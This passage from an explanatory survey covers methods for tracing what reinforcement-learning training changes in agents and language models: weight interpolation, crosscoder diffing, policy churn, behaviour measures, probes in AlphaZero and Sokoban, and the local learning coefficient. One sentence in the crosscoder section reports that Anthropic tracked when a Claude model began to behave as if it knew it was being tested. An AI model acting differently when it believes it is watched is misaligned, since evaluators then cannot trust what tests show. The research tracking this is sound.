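$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the loosely trained model, and at $\alpha=1$ the strictly trained one. Values in between gave intermediate behaviour. Above 1, the models exceeded time or memory limits less often than the strict model, and below 0 they did so more often than the loose one. On problems that both solved, the $\alpha=2$ model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's. At more extreme values the models broke down, often running out of tokens before they gave a usable answer.

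This is stronger causal evidence than a match between changed weights and active units, because the researchers set the weights and the behaviour changed accordingly in both directions. The comparison is also well matched because the training runs differed only in the reward. But the experiment needed the whole weight difference, so it does not identify a small group of responsible weights. It also did not isolate a tendency to write slow programs. Between −0.5 and 1.5, wrong answers and crashes increased as slow programs became rarer, so the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat.

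### A large gain from a small change

A weight change can improve a long chain of reasoning by altering only how the model begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a model with public training data, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Without reinforcement learning, the model solved 42 per cent of a set of maths problems. It solved 78 per cent when the researchers supplied the first two tokens of its answer, a full stop with two line breaks and then the word "Okay". The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 75 per cent.

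Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in the researchers' own training run. The trained and untrained models' token probabilities differed most for the first two tokens, and were similar afterwards when both models received the same text. The untrained model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued an opening the trained model had written. A weight edit that made the untrained model more likely to choose the opening had a similar effect.

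Given these results, a transplanted weight pattern that raises a model's maths score from 42 to 75 per cent may contain new mathematical skill, or it may only make the model start its answer in a way that brings out a skill it already had. Similarly, Cai and colleagues' transplants matched the trained model's reasoning performance while changing a small number of tokens. One could test the two explanations by giving the model the same opening with and without the transplant and checking whether the transplant still helps. Wang and colleagues' main evidence comes from two models and mostly from maths, so other skills may depend less on the opening.

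### Comparing learned features

Some researchers compare what a model represents internally before and after training, instead of comparing its weights. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activity of both versions with one list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature might stand for a programming language or an apology. The crosscoder also learns how strongly each feature contributes to each version's activity. If a feature contributes to only one version, training may have added or removed it.

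*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used separate crosscoders to compare a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning and a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. Both versions shared most of their features with the base model. The few features specific to one model had very different distributions after the two kinds of training.

Standard crosscoders do not always separate the models cleanly, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the feature list for each model. It also reports that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when the model began to behave as if it knew it was being tested.

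A feature that appears only after training may have no effect on what the model does, so it needs a causal test as much as a changed weight does. Such tests can be hard to interpret because the crosscoder's description of the model's internal activity is only approximate. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares a base model with one trained to call external tools. The trained model used tools correctly 19 per cent of the time, but this rose to an average of 50 per cent when its internal activity was replaced by the crosscoder's reconstruction. The base model also rose, from zero to 7 per cent. An exact reconstruction would have changed neither figure. Researchers who strengthen or remove a single feature therefore have to compare the result with the reconstructed model, or they will attribute the crosscoder's effect to the feature.

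*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a test called constructive model diffing. The method builds the difference between a base model and a reasoning model out of interpretable parts, such as checking a result or backtracking. It then measures how much of the reasoning model's performance these parts recover. High recovery would show that they are enough to produce the improvement, though other parts might do so equally well.

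## How can one see what the agent now does differently?

One can give two checkpoints the same observations and compare the probabilities they give to each action. This is more direct than listing changed weights or features, which doesn't describe how the agent behaves. Swapping or rescaling units doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison also shows when a small weight change has a large effect, which *Moments Matter* (2026) describes as a core difficulty in keeping reinforcement learning stable.

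### Comparing two checkpoints on the same observations

Suppose we show two checkpoints of the driving agent three observations and get these invented probabilities.

| Observation | Checkpoint | Left | Right | Carry on | Speed up | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind a slower vehicle | Earlier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | Later | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
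| Open road | Earlier | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| | Later | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Vehicle close by in the left lane | Earlier | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| | Later | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The simplest summary is the share of observations in which the most probable action changed. Another is the amount of probability that moved from some actions to others, called the total variation distance:

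$$W(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big|$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the probabilities as ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}$$

| Observation | Top action changed? | Probability moved | KL divergence |
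|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind a slower vehicle | Yes | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Open road | Yes | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Vehicle close by in the left lane | No | 0.29 | 0.79 |

On the open road, the agent will drive almost exactly as before, even though its top action changed. With a vehicle in the left lane, the agent has almost stopped steering into that vehicle, but its top action stayed the same. KL divergence is highest in the second case because it heavily weights actions that used to be common and have become rare. It also depends on the order of the checkpoints, and swapping them lowers the divergence for that observation from 0.79 to 0.32.

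The choice of observations can matter as much as the choice of measure. With the three situations weighted equally, the average probability moved is 0.24 and the share of changed top actions is 67 per cent. If the car instead spends 90 per cent of its time on the open road and 5 per cent in each of the other two situations, the average falls to 0.05, but the share of changed top actions rises to 95 per cent.

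*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) compares policies on the states they visit, averaged over all the policies. For two checkpoints, one could take half the observations from each checkpoint's driving.

Hussing and colleagues compared separate training runs, which can produce different behaviour even when their returns are similar. A change between two checkpoints of one run may therefore not occur in another. Their method keeps a policy more random where its value estimates are uncertain. On 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced divergence between runs by up to a factor of about 100 while performance stayed competitive, so much of the usual variation between runs seems unnecessary for a good return.

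### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how often an agent's preferred action, the one with the highest estimated value, changes during training. They studied two agents that learn Q-values, a variant of DQN and a larger agent called R2D2, on 15 Atari games. They compared each network with its copy from one update earlier, using states from the replay buffer. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for the DQN variant and 6 per cent for R2D2.

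Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change an agent's preferred action in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. At that rate, an agent that trains for ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

Much of this change does not improve the agent. Late in training, when scores had stopped rising, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly. Schaul and colleagues point out that many policies can earn the same return, for example because some actions have no effect while a character is falling.

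Because of churn, a comparison of checkpoints needs a baseline. Two checkpoints of such an agent may prefer different actions in 10 per cent of states even if they are only one update apart. Comparing each checkpoint with its immediate neighbours provides this baseline. A new preference that persists over many consecutive checkpoints is much better evidence of learning than one that appears in a single pair.

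Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **Interchangeable actions.** Giving the agent extra actions that duplicated existing ones made little difference.
- **Changing data.** Churn stayed high when they fixed the policy that generated the training data.
- **Moving targets.** Churn also stayed high when the network learned from returns that had actually occurred, which do not depend on its own changing estimates.
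- **Near-ties.** An algorithm that widens the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions reduced churn substantially.
- **Deep networks.** Churn dropped dramatically when they froze enough of the network to make the part still learning linear.

They concluded that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state. This remains a hypothesis, but the experiments make the most obvious alternatives unlikely.

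Churn can also help an agent explore new actions. In many games, the DQN variant still learned well without random actions after the first 2 per cent of training. Performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates restored most of the benefit, so exploration seems to need far less churn than training produces.

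### Reducing churn

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the batch it has just trained on. They argue that churn can compound, because an update made for one set of states shifts the value estimates in others, those estimates influence the next policy update, and that update shifts further values.

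The CHAIN method draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on those states. It reduced churn in every kind of agent measured, including PPO, whose clipping applies only to the actions in the training batch.

CHAIN often improved performance too. With networks four times the usual width, it raised PPO's average return over six runs from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot. CHAIN helped under both learning-rate settings tested for larger networks, so its penalty probably did more than slow learning down. Some results were less clear. On the hardest of six maze tasks with a fixed dataset, the score was 27 with a penalty on policy churn and 30 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

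These results can be consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration, because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and Schaul and colleagues had found that agents churn much more than exploration requires. An agent with less churn would also be easier to study, because more of the difference between its checkpoints would come from lasting changes.

### Measuring one behaviour

An average over all kinds of states can show that a policy changed without showing whether, say, it now tailgates. Rachum and colleagues propose measuring one behaviour at a time. They define a behaviour measure as any function that turns a policy into a single number,

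$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest

$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[1-\pi(\text{slow down}\mid o)\big]$$

Tailgating is the average probability that the agent does anything other than slow down, over a fixed set of observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead. If the set contained only the first observation in our example, tailgating would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.60.

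A behaviour measure is precise, but it may not match the behaviour it is named after. The formula in this example counts moving left as tailgating, although changing lane is a good way to avoid tailgating. The measure would therefore rise if the agent learned to overtake instead of braking.

Rachum and colleagues built HighJax, a version of the highway simulator for defining such measures, and used it to define a measure of collision-prone driving. They picked six observations in which the agent had moved left, moved right or sped up and then crashed two time steps later, with two observations for each action. The measure is

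$$m_c(\pi)=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\bar\pi(\text{left})+\bar\pi(\text{right})+\bar\pi(\text{speed up})\big)$$

where each $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of that action in its two observations. A policy that always repeats the fatal action scores 1, and one that never does scores 0.

They tracked this measure during the PPO run described at the start, which they had slowed so that the policy changed only slightly in each round. Survival rose to 0.85 over the first four million time steps as the agent slowed down and kept right. The agent then sped up and collided more often.

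Computing $m_c$ doesn't require any driving, because the observations are fixed. So it takes little compute and avoids random variation from the traffic, and researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect $m_c$. But $m_c$ doesn't measure how often the car gets into these situations. If a faster car meets dangerous traffic twice as often, it can crash twice as often while $m_c$ stays the same.

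The measure also does not explain why the behaviour changed. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods (attribution to training records, Shapley values and COUNTERPOL) could be adapted to explain a behaviour measure. They have not implemented any of these adaptations, so it is unknown whether the explanations would be useful.

### States the policy never visits

Rachum and colleagues also worry about observations that a policy never encounters. Training does not directly correct the network's responses to these observations, so its action probabilities for them may be arbitrary. A behaviour measure that includes them could change greatly between checkpoints even if the agent drives the same way.

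Their own collision measure could have this problem. In two of its six observations, the car is in the leftmost lane, but the agent was learning to keep right between one and four million time steps, so it probably saw few situations like these. A change in $m_c$ during that period could come partly from updates made in response to different traffic situations.

As one remedy, they suggest reweighting the observations to match a common distribution of states, but they did not test this. A simple precaution would be to check how often each checkpoint encounters situations similar to those used in the measure.

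They describe two other difficulties, using overtaking as an example. One policy may start to overtake 20 metres behind a vehicle and another 10 metres behind, so a measure based only on the 20-metre observation would wrongly suggest that the second policy rarely overtakes. Overtaking also involves moving left, speeding up and moving back, so a good measure would have to combine observations from all three stages.

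### Drawing a maze policy's choices

In a small maze, one can draw the policy's choices in every position at once. The forum post *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization* does this for a network that controls a mouse in a maze. The arrow at each position is the average of the possible directions, weighted by their probabilities. If the mouse goes up with probability 0.6, right with 0.3, and left and down with 0.05 each, the arrow points 0.55 units up and 0.25 to the right. Redrawing the arrows at successive checkpoints produces an animation of training.

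The drawings showed that the network learned to avoid different walls at different times. Neither a reward curve nor an average over all positions would reveal this. The post concludes that the network can't be using only the mouse's immediate surroundings, which was already known from the network's design. This follows only if the walls look alike up close. Otherwise, a network that used only the immediate surroundings could also learn to avoid them at different times.

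The arrows don't distinguish a mouse that goes left or right with probability 0.5 each from one that chooses all four directions equally, because neither gets an arrow. The drawing also doesn't show which positions the mouse reaches, or why it learned about one wall before another. The post suggests making a similar drawing for language models by plotting the scores they give to a few chosen sentences during training.

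### Searching for revealing episodes

Most tasks have too many states to draw, so one has to choose which episodes to watch. Watching from the usual starting position can be misleading, because the agent may do well there and badly elsewhere. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) describes REACT, a program that searches for starting states that lead to revealing episodes.

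REACT runs the policy from each of a random set of starting states. It favours episodes that follow a different path from the others, or that differ in how many states they cover and how confidently the policy acts. It then combines and slightly alters the best starting states, and repeats the process for 40 generations. On a small grid, it found starting positions from which the agent stood still; a random search sometimes missed these positions.

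Altmann and colleagues applied REACT to a simulated robot arm at three points in training. After 50,000 steps, the arm moved only roughly towards its target. After 100,000, it usually reached the target, but not always precisely or efficiently. After 150,000, it succeeded from a wide range of positions.

The researchers scored each set of episodes by how much the total reward varied between them, which they call fidelity. They compared REACT to choosing starting states at random and to a search that optimized fidelity directly.

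| Training steps | REACT | Direct search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.37 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

REACT scored best on fidelity only at the earliest stage. Fidelity is an odd name for this score, because a policy that succeeds everywhere scores low even if the episodes represent it perfectly. The low scores at 150,000 steps mostly reflect the arm's consistency. Altmann and colleagues note that REACT's episodes still covered noticeably more of the space at that stage, which the score did not capture.

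The comparison between stages is also limited because REACT searches for starting positions separately for each policy. A difference between two sets of episodes can therefore come from the policies or from the starting positions. To isolate the change in the policy, one could collect the starting positions found at all three stages and run every checkpoint from each of them.

Some of the starting positions are also unlike those in training, when the arm always started at the same point and only the target's position varied. REACT kept the target fixed and varied where the arm started. These starts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they may reveal behaviour that rarely occurs in normal use. The episodes also don't show how training produced the agent's behaviour.

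### The smallest change that reaches a target return

COUNTERPOL creates a new policy to compare with an existing one. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, ask what the smallest change is that would raise or lower a policy's return to a chosen level. They look for the policy that minimises

$$\big|J(\pi)-R_{\text{target}}\big|+k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

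where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $k$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The program runs the current policy for a few episodes, estimates its return, adjusts the weights, and repeats until the return is close enough to the target.

In one test, the original policy landed a simulated spacecraft with an average return of 50. It descended slowly at first, then fell quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. Given a target return of 100, COUNTERPOL produced a policy that descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, the new policy started fast and fell freely before landing outside the flags. A two-legged walker that partly knelt on one leg became upright and faster with a higher target, and knelt more with a lower one. These descriptions are easy to understand, but they rely on the researchers' interpretation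 of a few episodes.

Deshmukh and colleagues also tested COUNTERPOL on three training checkpoints in each of three simpler tasks, and it got close to nearly all the target returns. They report that nearer targets generally needed fewer rounds of changes, but balancing a pole on a cart was an exception. Starting from a return of 368, COUNTERPOL needed about 1,340 rounds to reach a target of 250 but only 108 to reach 50, so the difference in return is a poor guide to how much a policy has to change.

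The result may not be the smallest possible change, either. The penalty makes distant targets hard to reach, so the program regularly replaces $\pi_0$ with the latest policy. It then penalises only the distance from that policy, so the total distance from the original can grow. Rachum and colleagues add that several equally small changes may exist, and that someone still has to inspect the new policy to find out how it differs.

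COUNTERPOL shows one way a policy could have improved, which may differ from how it did improve during training. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their objective becomes that of a standard training method that limits the size of each policy change. With that target, COUNTERPOL in effect trains the agent further.

One could use COUNTERPOL to study a real training run, although Deshmukh and colleagues did not. One would start from an early checkpoint, set the target to a later checkpoint's return, and compare the resulting policy with the later checkpoint. If the driving agent had started moving left more often on an empty road, but the COUNTERPOL policy earned the same return without doing so, the agent did not need that habit to reach its new return. The habit could be churn or a side effect of learning something else. If both policies had learned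 to brake for small gaps, braking would be a plausible reason for the improvement. One could test this by restoring the early checkpoint's action probabilities for small gaps only, letting the agent drive, and measuring how much of the extra return disappears.

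## When do concepts and plans appear inside the agent's network?

Comparing two checkpoints' behaviour can show that a driving agent has begun to brake for small gaps, but not what its network computes before it brakes. The network might estimate how soon the car will hit the vehicle ahead, or just respond when one number in the observation is small. Researchers look for intermediate results such as this estimate in the activations, which are the outputs of the network's units for a given input.

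### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. For the driving agent, the concept could be the number of seconds until a collision at current speeds. One would calculate this time for several thousand observations, feed the observations to the policy network, record the 64 activations of one hidden layer, and fit a weighted sum of those activations to the calculated times. The policy's own weights stay fixed. Training a new probe for every layer of every checkpoint, on the same observations, shows when the concept became easy to predict from the activations, and in which layers.

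The usual score for a numerical concept is

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m (c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value for observation $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of the concept, it scores 0.75.

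A network cannot add information about the road to what is already in the observation, so a rising probe score means that the network has put that information into a form a simple model can read. The probe has to be simple because a large enough one could work out the seconds to collision by itself and would score well at every checkpoint.

### AlphaZero's chess concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network takes a position, gives each move a probability and predicts the outcome of the game. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed this network across a million-step training run in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). The network has 20 main layers, with 16,384 activations each.

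Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formula for judging a position has separate terms for king safety, piece mobility and other features. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a position contains a fork or a pin. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so a change in the score had to come from the network, not from a change in the kind of game AlphaZero was playing. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board, and probes to predict random numbers.

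Each "what-when-where plot" shows the probe's score for one concept as height, with training step and layer as the other two axes. Stockfish's overall judgement of a position was hard to read from the network for the first 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps the score at the tenth layer had passed 0.75, so the probe's typical error was less than half the spread of Stockfish's judgements. The score levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps.

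One concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Its score rose from layer to layer, which suggests that the network itself computes at least one move ahead, before the search program starts.

In well-trained networks, probe scores for other concepts, including threats and imbalances in material, peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Probing only the last layer would have missed it. A low score is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Several concepts about pawns scored poorly in every layer, but this may be because a penalty forced each probe to ignore most of the activations, and information about pawns may be spread over many of them.

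### AlphaZero's progress and human chess history

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of the outcome from a few concepts at each checkpoint. Material began to help predict this estimate at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. When the researchers predicted the estimate from piece counts alone, the implied values of the pieces settled close to those beginners learn.

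Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, came to a similar view by reading 100 games from each pairing of successive checkpoints before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misvalued material, and that the next two improvements came mainly from better handling of king safety. The agreement is reassuring because his method had little in common with the regression.

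Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version in 82 per cent of games from tactical openings and 77 per cent from positional ones. The positional openings also produced more draws, which lower the win rate regardless of what the two versions have learned. The later version's rating advantage was 365 points from tactical openings and 343 from positional ones.

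AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, while those of human players became more varied over the centuries. An untrained network gives all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, which is an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. Almost all recorded human games from before 1800 begin by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of their first moves is 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it was 1.87 bits in top-level play. The 0.33 figure comes from just 135 games, and AlphaZero's training deliberately adds randomness to its choice of moves, so the directions of change are more informative than the exact numbers.

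Some of what AlphaZero learned depended on chance. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second run, but the choice of opening moves varied more. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs settled on the Berlin Defence as Black's reply, with probabilities of 89 and 93 per cent, while the other two preferred an older pawn move, with 86 and 89 per cent. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally. Standard openings took hold between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, but McGrath and colleagues expect that this timing would shift if the program that generates the games received new copies of the network more or less often.

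### A readable concept may have no effect

A probe doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the activations. In the toy driving policy from earlier, the hidden unit H2 is active when the car is fast and the gap is small. If we set both weights leaving H2 to zero, a probe could still read H2's output perfectly, but that output would no longer influence any action.

The probe may also detect something that is correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. If small gaps nearly always occur in dense traffic, a probe for small gaps can score well on a network that represents only the density. Testing the probe on new observations doesn't reveal this if gaps and density are correlated there too. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their own evidence as correlational.

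They also explain why it is difficult to remove a single concept in an experiment. Editing the chess position to remove one concept can change others. If a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem, but may create a combination of activations that never occurs in play and makes the later layers produce nonsense.

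Probing is also limited to concepts that someone has thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tried to overcome this limit by searching AlphaZero's activations for new concepts, using the system's training history to pick out complex positions. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of these concepts.

### Looking for plans in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning nobody gave it a separate model of the game for trying out moves. Its network has three layers that carry their activations from one time step to the next, and it updates those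 activations three times before each move.

Researchers already knew that agents of this type solve more puzzles when forced to wait before their first move. This looks like planning, but other mechanisms might produce the same improvement. Bush and colleagues call something planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

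The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. In either case, the label is "never" if the agent doesn't do so in the rest of the episode. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to run each episode to its end before labeling the squares.

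The network has 32 activations per layer for each square, and a probe for one square needs only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the raw contents of the square. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a square's activations can carry information from across the board, while its raw contents cannot. The result shows that the network has brought distant information to the right place, but not whether this information serves as a plan.

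When the probes' predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. In some examples, a longer route replaced an early one that was impossible. In others, a new wall appeared during the episode and the route changed to avoid it. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but as individual cases they are more suggestive than conclusive.

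### Changing the agent's plan

To test whether these activations affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a longer one. Normally the agent takes the short route. A trained probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each possible answer $k$, and the researchers added this list to the activations $g$ of a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The intervention added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. In 200 puzzles the agent had to walk the long way, and in another 200 it had to push a box the long way. The table compares the probes' weights with random numbers of similar overall size.

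| Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from probes | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, from probes | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random | 32% | 31% | 4% |

For the agent's route, results vary widely between the five random sets. At the third layer, they average 28 per cent with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than half of the puzzles. Almost any disturbance to the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent. The third-layer results for the box puzzles are more convincing, with 81 per cent success against 4 per cent for the random sets.

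Probing alone could not rule out that the agent ignored the information the arrows described, but the intervention experiment makes that very unlikely. In the examples the researchers show, the arrows on other squares also changed to fit the new route, so the edit seems to have changed the whole plan and not just the next move. However, the puzzles were handmade, and the edits may have put the network into states it would not reach by itself.

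### When planning emerged

Bush and colleagues then saved a checkpoint after every million time steps for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before acting. How well the probes could decode the plan was strongly correlated with the number of extra puzzles solved. Waiting helped reliably only after the probes could decode the plan well.

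Many things improve during the first 50 million steps of training, so a correlation between two of them is modest evidence that one depends on the other. Bush and colleagues' more specific finding is that waiting began to help at about the time the agent became able to use extra steps to improve its plan. A stronger test would repeat the interventions at each checkpoint. If the probes' weights could be used to steer the agent at 10 million steps but waiting did not help until 20 million, the agent would have had a working plan before it could refine one.

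They also report evidence of planning in a network without this recurrent design, and in a version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Measuring complexity from the regret

To use a probe, researchers must first choose a concept to look for. They can also look for stages of learning without choosing a concept, by measuring how precisely training has had to set the weights. For this they use the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduced as a measure of a network's complexity. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracked the LLC during a language model's training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning.

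They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own. Take a checkpoint at which no small change to the weights would lower the regret. Now consider all the nearby weight settings that raise it by less than some small amount $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

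and $\lambda$ is the LLC. Suppose there are two weights, and moving them by $a$ and $b$ raises the regret by $a^2+b^2$. The region is then a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the second weight doesn't matter and the regret rises by $a^2$ alone, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Directions in which the weights can move freely don't add to the LLC. Rescaling a ReLU unit moves the weights in such a direction.

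Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so Elliott and colleagues estimate the LLC. They let the weights move randomly near the checkpoint, pulled towards low regret and towards their starting values, and multiply the average rise in regret by a constant. In their experiments the constant was 1,000, so an average rise of 0.03 gives an LLC of 30.

The theory concerns an idealised learner that spreads probability over all weight settings and revises it after each episode. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

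$$F = nG+\lambda\log n$$

where $G$ is the regret. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and an LLC of 30, and a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and an LLC of 130. After 1,000 episodes, $F$ is about 307 for the simple policy and 918 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the simple policy. The preference switches at about 11,700 episodes, because regret counts in proportion to $n$ and complexity only in proportion to its logarithm.

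From this, Elliott and colleagues predicted that real training would move through plateaus separated by sudden drops in regret, with the LLC rising at each drop. Real training follows gradients, unlike the idealised learner, and they describe the relation between the two as an open problem. Their theorem also requires that no episode can have a higher return than the best policy's average return from the same starting point. A game with dice breaks this condition because a lucky roll can push the return above that average.

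### Stages in a cheese-finding task

Elliott and colleagues tested the predictions in one environment, an 11-by-11 grid in which a mouse has to reach cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The environment has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and check what the policy did in every state.

Both predictions held. Many runs went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with the same settings, the average LLC was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

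The researchers had chosen those settings because they made two clear transitions most likely. With other settings, some runs skipped the middle stage. A simple formula based on the settings predicted when the mouse would begin heading for the corner to within about 9 per cent, but it did not use the LLC, so its accuracy doesn't support the theory. It is also unsurprising that a policy that takes account of the cheese needs more precisely set weights than one that ignores it. The result is good evidence that the LLC tracks complexity in this task, but weaker evidence that a trade-off between regret and complexity drives training from one stage to the next.

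If training had stopped in the second stage, the mouse would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner but walked away from cheese placed in many other locations. Elliott and colleagues suggest that simple policies of this kind can hold back better, more complex ones.

### Changes inside a settled policy

In the third stage, the LLC fell slowly in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Training apparently simplified how the network computed the same behaviour.

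Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) divided the network into six components to find out which parts were involved (*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*). A susceptibility measures how much the complexity of one component would change if a particular starting state became slightly more common in training. In the run they illustrate, only states with the cheese above or to the left of the mouse had large susceptibilities during the first two stages. States with the cheese in other directions also developed large susceptibilities during the transition to the third stage. The states then formed two clusters, which later merged as all the susceptibilities shrank.

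To check these patterns, the researchers changed which starting states the agent trained on. They report that the states that stood out in the first stage help cause the later transition to the third. They also edited activations to steer the mouse, much as Bush and colleagues did. On average, the mouse was harder to steer away from the directions that the susceptibilities had singled out.

These results come from a task so small that the stages were visible in the policy even without the LLC. In a larger agent, a jump in the LLC would show that something had changed but not what, so researchers could train probes on the checkpoints around the jump to find out. They could also test whether the late simplification matters by running an early and a late checkpoint from the third stage in grids with walls that neither had encountered in training.

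## What do values, errors and replayed experience reveal during training?

Probes and LLC estimates take extra computation at every checkpoint. A learning algorithm already produces several numbers that a developer can record with almost no extra computation, including the estimated values of actions, the errors in those estimates, the randomness of the policy, and the priority of each stored experience. Each of these can rise or fall for more than one reason.

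### Errors and replay priority

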